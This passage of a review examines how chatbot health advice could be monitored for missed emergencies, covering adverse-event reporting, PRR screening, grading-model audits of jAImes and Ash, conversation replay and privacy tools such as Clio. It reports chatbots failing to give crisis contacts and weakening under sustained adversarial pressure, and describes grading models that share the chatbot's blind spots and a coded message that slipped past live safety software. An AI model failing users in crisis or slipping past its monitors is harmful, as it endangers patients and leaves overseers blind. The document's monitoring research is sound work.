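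The conversation also has to be kept until somebody reports it. When a user declines to have sensitive mental-health messages stored, Liu and Liu would let the developer keep an encrypted copy for a brief fixed period, then delete it unless someone had reported a possible adverse event. A shorter period protects privacy better, but the copy might be deleted before a patient who spent three weeks in hospital could report the harm.

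Anonymous reporting would encourage reports from people embarrassed by what they typed, but it would prevent investigators from asking them questions or obtaining their medical records. VAERS collects identities, but the CDC removes names, dates of birth and addresses before publication. The FDA's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Questions and Answers* states that staff will contact reporters if they need further information. Removing the name from a chatbot transcript would not be enough, because details of work, family and illness in a long conversation can identify the user. The regulator could publish a summary and keep the transcript confidential.

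A fully anonymous scheme would also make duplicates hard to identify, since the user, a spouse, the hospital and the developer might all report the same event. To address this, the chatbot could attach a random reference number to each conversation. Anyone who reported the conversation could quote the number, and the developer could find the original without receiving the patient's medical records.

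A developer or a regulator could hold the database. A developer could check reports against its logs most easily, but it would be judging its own product. A regulator would be more independent and could compare products. Liu and Liu also consider an independent safety body, funded by an industry levy, regulatory fees, public money or subscriptions. All of these except subscriptions would generally need new law or regulation.

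A single database would be better than several, whoever runs it. The FDA was spending about $37 million a year on seven adverse-event databases before it began to merge them. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the EU's rules on AI incidents send reports to different authorities with no mandate to combine or publish them. Publishing reports also has risks. In *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, the Association of Immunization Managers worries that search results on the new FDA platform lack important details of what happened and how patients fared, and so could mislead the larger audience now reading them.

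### What a report should contain

The VAERS form records the type of vaccine, the date of vaccination, when the problem began, and the patient's illnesses, medicines and medical history. A report of chatbot harm needs an equivalent for each of these, and some fields that vaccine reports don't have.

| Field | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Product, model version and settings | Developers change models often, and a fault may affect only one version |
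| Date and time of each message, with time zone | To establish whether the advice came before the patient delayed care |
| Language and country | A chatbot may perform worse in some languages, and emergency services differ |
| Transcript, shared with consent | To see what the user disclosed and what the chatbot replied |
| Urgency of care that the chatbot recommended | To separate a missed emergency from good advice that the user ignored |
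| What the user had planned to do beforehand | To judge whether the chatbot changed the decision |
| Other advice the user received | A relative, website or nurse may have said the same thing |
| Care sought, with place and time | To measure the delay |
| Diagnosis and outcome | To judge how urgent the condition was and whether injury followed |
| Age, sex, existing illnesses and medicines | To identify groups at higher risk |
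| Who is reporting | A relative may not know what the user was thinking |

The transcript is the most valuable field in a report. With it, the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning could have checked whether the chatbot had recommended bromide as a food ingredient. A single screenshot is much weaker evidence because it may leave out an earlier message mentioning a symptom that should have changed the chatbot's answer.

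Recording the model version would let investigators compare reports from before and after an update. Many users don't know which version they are using, so the product should fill in that field automatically. Liu and Liu want developers to keep a log of changes for each release, including changes to prompts, interfaces and connections to other data, because these can alter the advice even when the underlying model stays the same.

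Long forms discourage people, so a user should be able to submit a report with only a transcript and a sentence about what happened. The developer could supply the technical fields, and a clinician could add the diagnosis later.

### Asking users and patients directly

Most injured users will never look for a reporting form, mainly because they do not connect the injury with the chatbot. The chatbot could instead follow up a day or two after a conversation about symptoms and ask whether the user sought care. Users who did could then report where they went and what the clinician found.

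Vaccine programmes have tried similar follow-up by text message. Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large US health system, invited people to complete surveys after COVID-19 vaccination. *A Texting- and Internet-Based Self-Reporting System for Enhanced Vaccine Safety Surveillance* found that about 8% of 2.09 million vaccinated patients completed at least one survey within 35 days. Participation was highest among people aged 61 to 70 (12.1%) and lowest among parents of children aged 12 to 17 (0.9%).

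Other programmes have had higher response rates. *SMS-Based Active Surveillance of Adverse Events following Immunization in Children* reports 28% in an Italian study and cites rates of 70% to 90% elsewhere. Part of the gap may come from how researchers count responses. Many programmes send one short question first, ask for details only if the answer is yes, and base the response rate on that first contact. The Italian study collected everything at once. A chatbot could also start with one short question, and it would avoid a problem that *Safety of Four COVID-19 Vaccines* describes in Australia, where scams had made people wary of links in text messages.

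Survey results may be biased if people who come to harm are more or less likely to answer than people who recover. *Short-Term Active Safety Surveillance of the Spikevax and Nuvaxovid Priming Doses* warns that a survey will overestimate the rate of adverse events if people who had one are keener to respond. But a survey could instead underestimate the rate of missed emergencies, because people who are dead or in intensive care can't respond.

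Suppose a chatbot tells 10,000 users to wait and 100 of them turn out to have an emergency, a true rate of 1%. Suppose also that 8% of the other 9,900, or 792 people, answer a follow-up question. If only 2% of the 100 answer, two of the 794 replies will come from people who had emergencies, or 0.25%. If anger leads 20% of them to answer, the count will be 20 of 812, or 2.5%. These estimates differ by a factor of ten although the true rate is the same, and the developer cannot tell from the replies how likely users with emergencies were to answer. Adjusting for age or language would help only to the extent that those characteristics explain who answers.

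The developer would also have to choose whom to ask. If it asked only after conversations that its software had flagged as possible emergencies, it would leave out the emergencies the software missed. A random sample of all health conversations would avoid this, although most of the answers would concern minor complaints. The question might also prompt someone who is still unwell to see a doctor, which would be good for the patient but would make people in the sample safer than other users.

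Emergency departments could also ask every arriving patient, "Did you ask an AI chatbot about this problem, and what did it advise?" Au Yeung and colleagues recommend a similar routine for people with new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour. Clinicians would ask these patients about chatbots as they already ask about drugs and alcohol. They would record which systems the patient used, whether the answers influenced important decisions, and whether the patient consents to a review of the transcripts. A standard entry in the record would also prevent ambiguous notes like the one on Winters.

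This question reaches people who would never file a report, but only if they go to hospital. In a hypothetical group of 100 chatbot users with an emergency, the chatbot sends 80 to the emergency department and tells 20 to wait. Of the 80, 76 go, and 12 of the 20 told to wait arrive later, after getting worse. The hospital therefore sees 88 patients, of whom 12 (14%) received the wrong advice, compared with 20% of all 100 users. Of the 12 users who never arrived, eight had received the wrong advice, and those eight may have recovered, gone to another doctor or died at home.

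A patient who has just learned that he had a heart attack may also remember the chatbot's advice as more reassuring than it was. Unconscious or confused patients can't answer, although a relative sometimes can. Staff would need to ask every patient about chatbot use, because asking only those who arrived late would make it seem more common among them.

### Screening reports for signals

Once a database holds thousands of reports, investigators need a way to decide which ones to read first. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple method using Yellow Card data. The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of one product's reports that concern a particular problem with the same share for all other products:

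PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about chatbot X and 1,000 about all other chatbots:

| | Delayed care | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | c = 40 | d = 960 | 1,000 |

Delayed care accounts for 20 of the 200 reports about X (10%) and 40 of the 1,000 reports about the others (4%). The PRR is 10% divided by 4%, or 2.5. If delayed care had made up 4% of X's reports too, X would have had eight such reports instead of 20.

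A high ratio can arise by chance when there are few reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common set of thresholds: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports of the problem, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance. Chatbot X meets all three thresholds. Its chi-square is about 11.4 after the usual correction for small numbers, and the 95% confidence interval for its PRR runs from about 1.5 to 4.2.

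Clinicians would then read the 20 reports, look for duplicates, check the transcripts and see whether the cases share anything, such as a symptom or model version. Cutroneo and colleagues stress that the statistics only screen reports and cannot confirm that a product caused harm.

News coverage can inflate the PRR even when the product hasn't changed. If a lawsuit against X's developer led 20 more people to report old cases of delayed care, a would rise to 40 and the total for X to 220. The PRR would rise from 2.5 to about 4.5. Drug-safety researchers call this notoriety bias, and *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* notes that publicity can stimulate reports of already known reactions. Investigators could check when the reports arrived, or recalculate the PRR using only reports from before the coverage.

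Publicity about a different problem can hide a signal. If news stories about delusions brought in 400 more reports about X, none concerning delayed care, the 20 delayed-care reports would make up 3.3% of X's 600 reports, and the PRR would fall to 0.83. This is a realistic danger for chatbots because mental-health cases have dominated the early lawsuits and support-group accounts.

Even without publicity, the PRR is not a rate of harm, because its formula doesn't include the number of users. Suppose X has 100 million health users and all the other chatbots together have 50 million. X would have 0.2 reports of delayed care per million users, a quarter of the others' rate of 0.8, despite its PRR of 2.5. A chatbot that was equally bad at everything might have a PRR of about 1 for every problem, since its reports would be spread across problems in the usual proportions.

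The method also depends on how the database labels a report. Cutroneo and colleagues consider voluntary reports most useful for rare, serious events that drugs often cause. Strokes and heart attacks are common even without chatbot use, so a label such as "stroke" would make it hard to distinguish harm from coincidence. "Delayed care after chatbot advice" describes the failure itself and would be easier to screen. Comparing versions of the same chatbot may also work better than comparing products, because one product could account for most reports.

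All of this needs far more reports than anyone has collected. Cutroneo and colleagues treat a database of 500 reports as small. The Human Line Project had 185 usable accounts, and few of those would have concerned a physical emergency.

### Published proposals and the objections to them

Reiter wants governments to require chatbot companies to report safety problems and to make reporting easy for users, perhaps by extending existing product safety rules. Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting the Yellow Card scheme to mental-health harms from AI. Clinicians would identify cases, researchers and developers would use the reports to find and fix the cause, and regulators would check that the fix worked. Their paper concerns psychosis, but the same division of work would suit missed emergencies. Liu and Liu's scheme is the most detailed. Users, caregivers and clinicians would have standard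 ways to report problems, and developers would regularly publish counts of adverse events by severity.

One objection to a reporting system is its cost. Liu and Liu consider basic adverse-event reporting one of the cheaper safeguards, but they expect independent audits and continuous monitoring to be expensive and acknowledge that no validated cost figures exist. Heavy requirements could also favour the largest companies and divert staff from safety work to paperwork. A scheme could reduce these risks by limiting small developers' reports to deaths and serious injuries, and requiring near-miss summaries and follow-up surveys only for products with millions of users.

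Privacy is harder to protect in general-purpose chatbots than in products dedicated to health. Liu and Liu designed their safeguards for health products and caution that extending them to a chatbot people use for everything could mean scanning all conversations to find the medical ones. A form that users choose to submit avoids the scanning but has the low reporting rates of passive surveillance. Au Yeung and colleagues raise a similar concern about secure logs that would work like flight recorders, because the conversations investigators most need are often the most intimate.

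Publishing the number of reports could also scare people away from a useful product. The CDC has seen publicity increase reports to VAERS and feed the misconception that vaccines are dangerous. A user who avoids chatbots after reading an alarming total may miss advice that would have sent them to hospital in time. Publishing the number of health conversations as well would give readers some sense of scale, though under-reporting would still make the rate of harm look too low.

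A scheme limited to missed emergencies would also encourage over-triage. A developer could reduce its reports by having the chatbot send almost everyone with a symptom to hospital, and few people would complain about an unnecessary visit. The question at emergency departments could help detect this if staff also recorded how many patients came on a chatbot's advice and how many of them needed urgent care.

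The system could do little to monitor open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, because the developer has no logs of that use to search and cannot send follow-up questions. Reports from users, relatives and clinicians would be the only source, and the version field would depend on what the user remembered installing.

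## How can conversation logs be searched for missed emergencies?

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can search its stored conversations for missed emergencies. A filter first finds the conversations about health, and a language model then grades how urgent each problem was and what the chatbot advised. Clinicians read the conversations that the model flags, along with a random sample of the rest to check for emergencies the model missed.

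### Filtering and grading

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) carried out the first two steps on real ChatGPT conversations, working from outside OpenAI. They paid 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export and donate their chat histories, which held 202,590 conversations. Software grouped the conversations by topic, and a small language model labelled the messages in the health groups by purpose, such as asking about a symptom. This left 15,555 health conversations, or 7.7% of the total.

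One of the researchers checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 82. But the sample came from conversations that had passed the topic filter, so the check could not measure how many health conversations the filter had removed. The grouping used only the first ten exchanges of each conversation. Between 5% and 9% of conversations in each country fitted no topic, typically because they were very short, off-topic, full of code, or written in several languages.

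A filter like this could miss emergencies that come up late in a conversation about something else. Mittal and colleagues point out that users may mention a symptom in a chat about diet or exercise, partly because people disclose more to a chatbot than to a clinician. In one of their test cases, a parent using a hearing-support chatbot mentions signs of meningitis in a child who has had an ear infection. A filter for missed emergencies should therefore check every message and keep uncertain cases.

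The grading model then has to rate how soon the person needed care and how soon the chatbot told them to get it, and flag the conversation if the advice was less urgent than the need. Rating the need from the user's messages alone would be safer, because a reassuring answer from the chatbot could not affect the rating. The instructions also have to cover conditional advice, which the grading models in the retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues had to ignore.

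Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a general risk score instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview read each ChatGPT answer along with the last five exchanges, rated how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer had adequate safeguards, and then gave an overall score from 1 to 7. They counted a conversation as high-risk if any answer scored 3 or below. The share of high-risk conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. In a sample of 128 high-risk conversations, 56 lacked a referral that the user needed, and in some of these ChatGPT did not point to urgent care in a probable emergency. The researchers did not count the probable emergencies separately, so the study gives no rate of missed emergencies.

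The grades depended heavily on how much the grading model could read. For 5,657 conversations, the researchers also gave it a profile of the user drawn from earlier chats, and it changed about a quarter of its low-risk ratings to high-risk. A grading model that saw only Scott Winters's last few messages might have read about his groin tenderness but not his weeks in a recliner. Giving it the whole history would help, but would also mean processing far more of what users have disclosed.

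### The jAImes study

jAImes is a chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease. The Parkinson Stiftung, a German foundation, offers it free on its website. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, searched all the conversations from its first 129 days after launch day. The Lancet Regional Health – Europe published the study in September. The team calls its method CARE-LLM. It consists of automated grading, expert review, a check on a random sample, and a last step in which the operator fixes the type of failure found.

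jAImes is a much narrower product than ChatGPT. One model talks to the user, and a second drafts answers from a library of 221 documents. The instructions forbid diagnosis, dosing advice and changes to treatment. If a user mentions suicide or a sudden deterioration, jAImes is supposed to stop advising and direct them to emergency services. Its failure rates therefore can't be applied to a general chatbot, although the method could be.

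| Stage | Conversations |
|---|---|
| All conversations, 11 November 2025 to 20 March 2026 | 2,035 |
| Flagged by the grading model | 212 |
| Flagged, or given negative feedback by the user | 224 |
| Sent to specialists | 45 |
| Confirmed as critical events | 5 |
| Random sample of conversations rated good | 100 |
| Critical events found in that sample | 4 |

The grading model, Mistral Medium, rated 88.6% of the conversations good, 11.0% partially adequate and 0.4% inadequate. It also flagged some for human review. Florian Lange, the lead author, read those and the conversations with negative feedback, and passed 45 to two neurologists. They confirmed five critical events, about one for every 45 conversations Lange read.

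Three of the five critical events involved explicit suicidal thoughts. In two of these, jAImes gave emergency contacts, but the neurologists judged that the response fell short of the intended protocol. In the third, the clearest missed emergency in the study, a user wrote of suicidal thoughts shortly after a Parkinson's diagnosis, and jAImes offered no crisis contacts or direct support. The other two events were false information about a clinical trial and an exchange that a content filter cut off, apparently after the user tried to manipulate the chatbot.

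The four critical events in the random sample all concerned drugs. jAImes recommended memantine inappropriately for Parkinson's dementia, suggested a drug that is not a first choice for tremor, misstated how long a slow-release form of levodopa lasts, and mistook one medicine for another. The grading model had rated all four conversations as good. None of the four was a missed emergency, but a sample of 100 is too small to rule out that the grading model overlooked some.

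The sample also excluded some unflagged conversations because it was drawn only from those the model rated good. The model rated 232 conversations as less than good, but Lange read only 224 in total, so at least eight of the lower-rated conversations had no chance of human review. Sampling from all unflagged conversations would have made them eligible.

People who built and ran jAImes also took part in the study. Ssaman Mardi, whose company developed the chatbot under contract, shares first authorship and wrote the instructions for the grading model. The foundation's president, Jens Volkmann, is also an author. To limit the conflict of interest, only the two neurologists decided which events were critical, and neither had financial or governance ties to the company or the foundation. However, they work in the same hospital department as Volkmann, and they judged only 45 of the flagged conversations,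 the ones Lange had passed on.

Nobody monitored the conversations as they came in. The grading model ran once, after the 129 days were over, so a suicidal message from the first week could have gone unread for about four months. Even then, nobody could have contacted the user, because jAImes stores no identities. After finding the missed suicidal message, the team reconsidered the anonymity but kept it because it makes stigmatised problems easier to disclose. The team also strengthened the crisis instructions at the next scheduled maintenance.

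Users' ratings would have revealed little of this. Users gave feedback in 267 conversations (13.1%), and in 239 of those it was all positive. Lange and colleagues mention negative feedback for one of the five critical conversations, the one about the clinical trial.

### The load on reviewers

A larger search shows how quickly clinician review can become the bottleneck. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. A language model searched each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians did not review conversations that Ash's live safety software had caught, because that software shows the user a banner with crisis resources.

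The team investigated the 576 conversations that the grading model had flagged at least once among the first 10,000, from September 2025. Clinicians read the 276 that the live software had missed and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 45. Ash had given crisis resources in 42 of these. The other three, all about self-harm, counted as failures.

This was more reading than the clinicians could sustain, so for the December conversations the team required at least three flags out of four, which left 68 to read. The clinicians confirmed 35 and found no failures. The stricter rule would still have caught the three failures from September, because the model had flagged each at least three times.

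Stamatis and colleagues report three failures in 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38%, but many of the 800 were false alarms. Clinicians confirmed 80 of the conversations they read, and three failures in 80 is 3.75%.

Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random, without seeing the grading model's flags. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model had flagged all six and wrongly flagged five of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged conversations that were true cases, was 6 out of 11, or 55%.

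A detector with the same specificity would overwhelm reviewers at a general chatbot with false alarms. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users has one conversation, and 1,270 of these conversations are missed emergencies, as in the earlier illustration. At a specificity of 99.2%, the detector would raise about 1.9 million false alarms a week. Even if it caught every missed emergency, clinicians would have to read about 1,500 false alarms for each emergency it found.

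A developer could have clinicians read only a random sample of the flagged conversations to estimate how many were flagged correctly. It could also have a second, more careful model check whatever the first one flags. Ash's live software already does this, using a fast model to pick out possible cases and a slower one to check them.

### Signs of what happened next

A transcript sometimes also contains evidence of the outcome, most clearly when a user returns to say that they are in hospital or that a doctor asked why they hadn't come sooner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's privacy-protecting software to search 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs or decisions. They found similar evidence of outcomes. Some users had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, then returned with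 regrets such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one transcript at a time, for privacy reasons, and seldom saw what users did. This limit would matter even more for emergencies, because a patient who comes home after a week in hospital may well mention it in a new conversation. Only a search that connects conversations from the same account would link the hospital stay to the earlier advice.

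Repeated messages about a worsening symptom may reveal an emergency while there is still time to act, though they do not prove injury. For example, a user might report chest tightness on Monday, breathlessness on Tuesday and being unable to climb the stairs on Wednesday. A grading model that scores each message separately could miss this pattern. Developers could prioritize such conversations for early review, although people with anxiety or a long-term illness also describe the same symptoms repeatedly.

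Silence is much weaker evidence, because people stop writing for many reasons, including leaving for hospital on the chatbot's good advice. In the jAImes study, 42% of conversations consisted of a single message. Suppose 1,000 people describe chest pain and the chatbot misses an emergency in ten of them. If eight of those ten never write again, and neither do 42% of the other 990, about 424 people stop writing. Only eight of them, or 1.9%, had a missed emergency, compared with 1% of the original group.

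A user's silence is more informative if they had been writing regularly. Bowen Wan wrote to ChatGPT so often that a sudden stop would have stood out. But a lost phone or a switch to another chatbot would look the same in the log.

### Lessons from search-engine logs

Researchers who studied health using search-engine logs faced many of these problems. White and Horvitz (2013), in *From Health Search to Health Care*, analysed the searches of 9,740 people who had agreed to share their browsing data with Microsoft. For each person, they found the first search for a doctor or clinic and compared the health searches before and after it. Searches about symptoms peaked around that date and then fell. About three weeks later, searches for harmless explanations rose, perhaps because a doctor had reassured the patient.

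To help interpret the pattern, White and Horvitz surveyed 489 Microsoft employees about their last medical visit. Of those who had searched for the facility beforehand, 78% said they went within a week of the first search. But White and Horvitz could not confirm that anyone in the logs had gone to a doctor. Similarly, a chatbot user's request for the address of an emergency department does not confirm that the user went there.

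Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of Predicting Health Care Utilization Via Web Search Behavior*, inferred hospital visits from location. They counted a visit when someone searched Baidu, a Chinese search engine, on a phone within 200 metres of a hospital and appeared to stay there for at least 15 minutes. To exclude staff and neighbours, they dropped people who searched near medical facilities more than 15 times a month. The method could still mistake a visitor for a patient, and it missed patients who did not search while at the hospital. It could miss many emergencies this way, because a person having a stroke is unlikely to be using a phone.

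Another approach is to look for users who report a diagnosis. Hochberg, Allon and Yom-Tov (2020), in *Assessment of the Frequency of Online Searches for Symptoms Before Diagnosis*, studied people whose searches stated that they had one of 20 conditions, then looked at what they had searched for before the diagnosis. A chatbot developer could similarly find users who mention a recent heart attack and check what the chatbot told them in the days before it. This would miss people who died or never mentioned the diagnosis.

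Search logs have also revealed harm from products. Yom-Tov and Gabrilovich (2013), in *Postmarket Drug Surveillance Without Trial Costs*, looked for side effects in six months of searches by 176 million Yahoo users. They used the day a person first searched for a drug as the approximate start of treatment, and counted searches for each symptom before and after it. They compared these counts with those of people who never searched for the drug, so that they would not mistake a rise in searches for sneezing during pollen season for a side effect.

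For most of the 20 drugs examined, the ranking of side effects based on searches correlated with the number of reports to the FDA. The searches were better than the FDA reports at capturing milder reactions that appeared later, but worse at capturing sudden ones.

Investigators could adapt the method to chatbots by using the day of the advice as the starting date. They would compare users who described similar symptoms but received different advice, and count how many later mentioned a hospital stay or a new diagnosis. However, the finding about sudden reactions is discouraging because a missed emergency usually causes harm quickly.

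None of these methods can confirm what happened to an individual. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* describes a study that obtained both searches and medical records. Among 103 emergency patients who shared their Google histories, 6% of all searches concerned health, but 15% did in the week before the visit. Penn Medicine's *Health-related Google searches doubled in the week before patients' emergency department visits* reports that roughly half of patients were willing to share their histories.

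### Replaying a failed conversation

A flagged conversation shows that the chatbot failed once, but the chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Replaying the conversation measures how often it would make the same mistake. Investigators take the conversation up to the message that the chatbot mishandled, restore the same model version and instructions, and generate the next answer many times. If 12 of 50 new answers told the user to wait, the estimated failure rate would be 24% at that point in that conversation. The rate across all users would also depend on how many of them have similar conversations.

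Investigators can then replay the conversation, changing one detail at a time to find the cause. The Mount Sinai test did something similar with invented cases. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis only when the message included laboratory results. If that failure had occurred in a real conversation, investigators could have replayed it without the results to check whether they were responsible.

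Replaying conversations can also test whether a fix works, though the test needs to be repeated for each model. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) compared 18 chatbots in matched conversations about teenagers' mental health, with and without an added prompt that made the chatbot aware of teenage users. With the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5's failure rate on acute harm and safeguarding fell from 26.5% to 10.5%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate barely changed, from 51.8% to 48.5%.

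One successful rerun is weak evidence that a chatbot has been fixed. After strengthening the crisis instructions, the jAImes team retested the conversation about suicidal thoughts and got the intended response. A chatbot that still failed 30% of the time would pass a single rerun 70% of the time, but it would pass ten in a row less than 3% of the time.

The result also depends on what investigators count as a failure. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), test users with suicidal thoughts refused the chatbot's suggestions of outside help and then changed the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended help again in 99.3% of conversations, but it asked whether the user was safe in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. GPT-5.6 Luna asked in 90.7% of those replies. A test that counted only referrals would not show how rarely Gemini asked about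 safety.

Replaying only the opening message can also be misleading. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, repeatedly ran the same two harmful requests, one of them for specialised medical advice, on three open-weight models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing. The first answer was safe in 85% to 100% of runs, but by the eleventh turn the rate had fallen to between 38% and 61%. Most people with an emergency are not trying to defeat the safeguards, so the safety of the answers they get may decline less, but someone who keeps insisting that their symptoms are only indigestion still puts milder pressure on the chatbot.

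Longer replays are difficult because the recorded user was responding to the original answers. If the chatbot now says "call an ambulance", the next recorded message may make no sense. Another language model can play the user, but in the trial by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients poorly predicted how real ones behaved. Replaying one answer at a time from the recorded text is more reliable, but it cannot show how the new conversation would have ended.

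Replaying a conversation also requires access to the original model. Lange and colleagues note that past jAImes answers can't be reproduced exactly because AI companies retire models. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT when Winters's suit reached court, so an outsider could no longer replay his conversation in the product he had used.

### When the grader makes the same mistake as the chatbot

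A grading model can miss an emergency for the same reason the chatbot did. If the grading model discounted the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide, as ChatGPT Health did in the Mount Sinai test, it would approve the advice, and no clinician would review the conversation.

Suppose 1,000 users describe an emergency and the chatbot misses 100 of them. A grading model recognises 950 of the 1,000, a sensitivity of 95%. If the 50 it misses were unrelated to the chatbot's misses, it would catch about 95 of the 100 missed emergencies. But if both models tend to miss the same unusual cases, 40 of the grading model's 50 misses might be among those 100. It would then catch only 60 of them, even though its overall sensitivity is still 95%.

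The Ash audit may have this problem. Its grading model found all six true cases in the random sample, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 54% to 100%. Ash had also recognised the risk and given crisis resources in all six, so the result provides little evidence of how often the grading model catches cases that Ash misses. A better test would use known failures, including some that clinicians found without the model's help.

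Using a model from another company should reduce the overlap, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose Google's Gemini to grade ChatGPT. The grading model in the jAImes study was not part of the chatbot, but Mistral made both it and the model that drafted jAImes's answers. Models from different companies may still share weaknesses. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) note that many language models learn from overlapping text and go through similar training, so a weakness in one is a reason to check the others. They recommend automated screening with human review of flagged cases, but say that the grading models also need validation and continuing oversight.

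If the screening model makes the same mistake as the chatbot, checking only the flagged conversations will not reveal it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a concrete problem in all 128 high-risk conversations they read, which suggests few false alarms. They did not look for risky answers that Gemini had passed, and argue that any such answers would only make their estimates too low. That is reasonable for a minimum estimate of risk, but a safety monitor has to find the answers Gemini missed. Developers could also select some conversations without a language model, for example by picking out every message that mentions chest pain or trouble breathing.

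Simpler software also misses some warning signs. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the live safety software did not react, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

### What the logs leave out

A log contains only what the user typed, and users often leave out something important, as they did in the trial by Bean and colleagues. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, also found incomplete context among 11,000 real health conversations they filtered from public collections. If a man asks about heartburn without mentioning the pain in his left arm, a clinician reading the transcript may see nothing wrong with advice to take an antacid. At most, the clinician can note that the chatbot should have asked another question.

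Mittal and colleagues describe people who play down their symptoms because they are frightened, cannot afford care or do not want to lose a day's work. A conversation that reads as a minor complaint may therefore be an emergency, and reviewers who grade it as minor would undercount failures.

Ratings do not fill these gaps. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying conversations got more thumbs-up than average. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 students to submit ChatGPT conversations with a note on what they had wanted and whether they got it. The students rated their satisfaction 4.19 out of 5 on average, but 23.1% of the conversations failed at their task. The researchers judged failure from the students' notes and ratings, because the transcript alone was not enough to establish it. The students were mostly doing coursework and everyday tasks, so these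 figures do not apply to medical advice. However, a patient can also be pleased with an answer that later proves wrong.

The logs also omit anything users do but don't tell the chatbot about. Two conversations in which the chatbot tells the user to wait can both end with "thanks", even if one user calls a doctor anyway, recovers and never mentions the illness again, while the other follows the advice and dies.

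## Can logs be analysed without exposing what users said?

A clinician who has to judge whether a chatbot missed an emergency needs the user's age, symptoms and medical history, and the chatbot's exact words. Clinicians had to read the text to find the four serious errors that the jAImes grading model had passed. But these details also make health conversations some of the most sensitive data a company holds. Someone who has told a chatbot about a miscarriage or suicidal thoughts may not want a stranger to read it, whatever the reason.

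Several methods reduce this exposure, but they protect users from different people. Deleting names from the copies reviewers read makes it harder for them to recognise a user, but does not help if a hacker steals the original logs. Differential privacy limits what readers can learn about a user from a published statistic, though the developer's staff may still be able to read the original conversations.

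### Removing identifiers

The simplest method is to delete names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details before anyone reads the text. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested how well language models do this. The researchers generated 100 medical chats about invented patients and asked four small models to summarise each one without personally identifiable information. Depending on the model, the patient's age remained in 2% to 44% of the summaries, gender in 53% to 63%, symptoms in 27% to 92% and the disease in 39% to 73%.

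The models' instructions listed names and contact details for removal but not diseases, so the models left some of these details in. But an age, a gender and a few symptoms can together be enough for a colleague or neighbour to recognise someone.

Removing health information as well as contact details from chat logs would defeat the purpose of searching the logs for harms, because a clinician could not tell from what remained whether the chatbot had missed a stroke. Google's ATLAS system for studying chatbot use removes both, according to Annamalai and colleagues.

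### Summaries and clusters

Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations with Claude without having staff read them. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works in five main steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters.
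3. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster.
5. Another model reads the summaries and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

Clio shows analysts the titles, summaries and sizes of conversation clusters. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that employees cannot access raw conversations through Clio. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, Clio identified the correct broad topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. It costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

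Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The 94% accuracy applies only to topics, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing it for questions about how the model behaved, including whether it missed an emergency. If a question asks what Claude did wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", the tool will find a fault in every conversation. These errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's own traffic.

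Clio's minimum cluster sizes are a more basic problem. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, however serious. Suppose 7.7% of 250,000 conversations concern health, as in the ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected. If one in 1,000 of these health conversations describes an emergency and the chatbot misses 5.5% of emergencies, the sample will contain about 19 emergencies, of which the chatbot will miss about one. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the sample would need nearly 12 million conversations for the missed emergencies to form a cluster.

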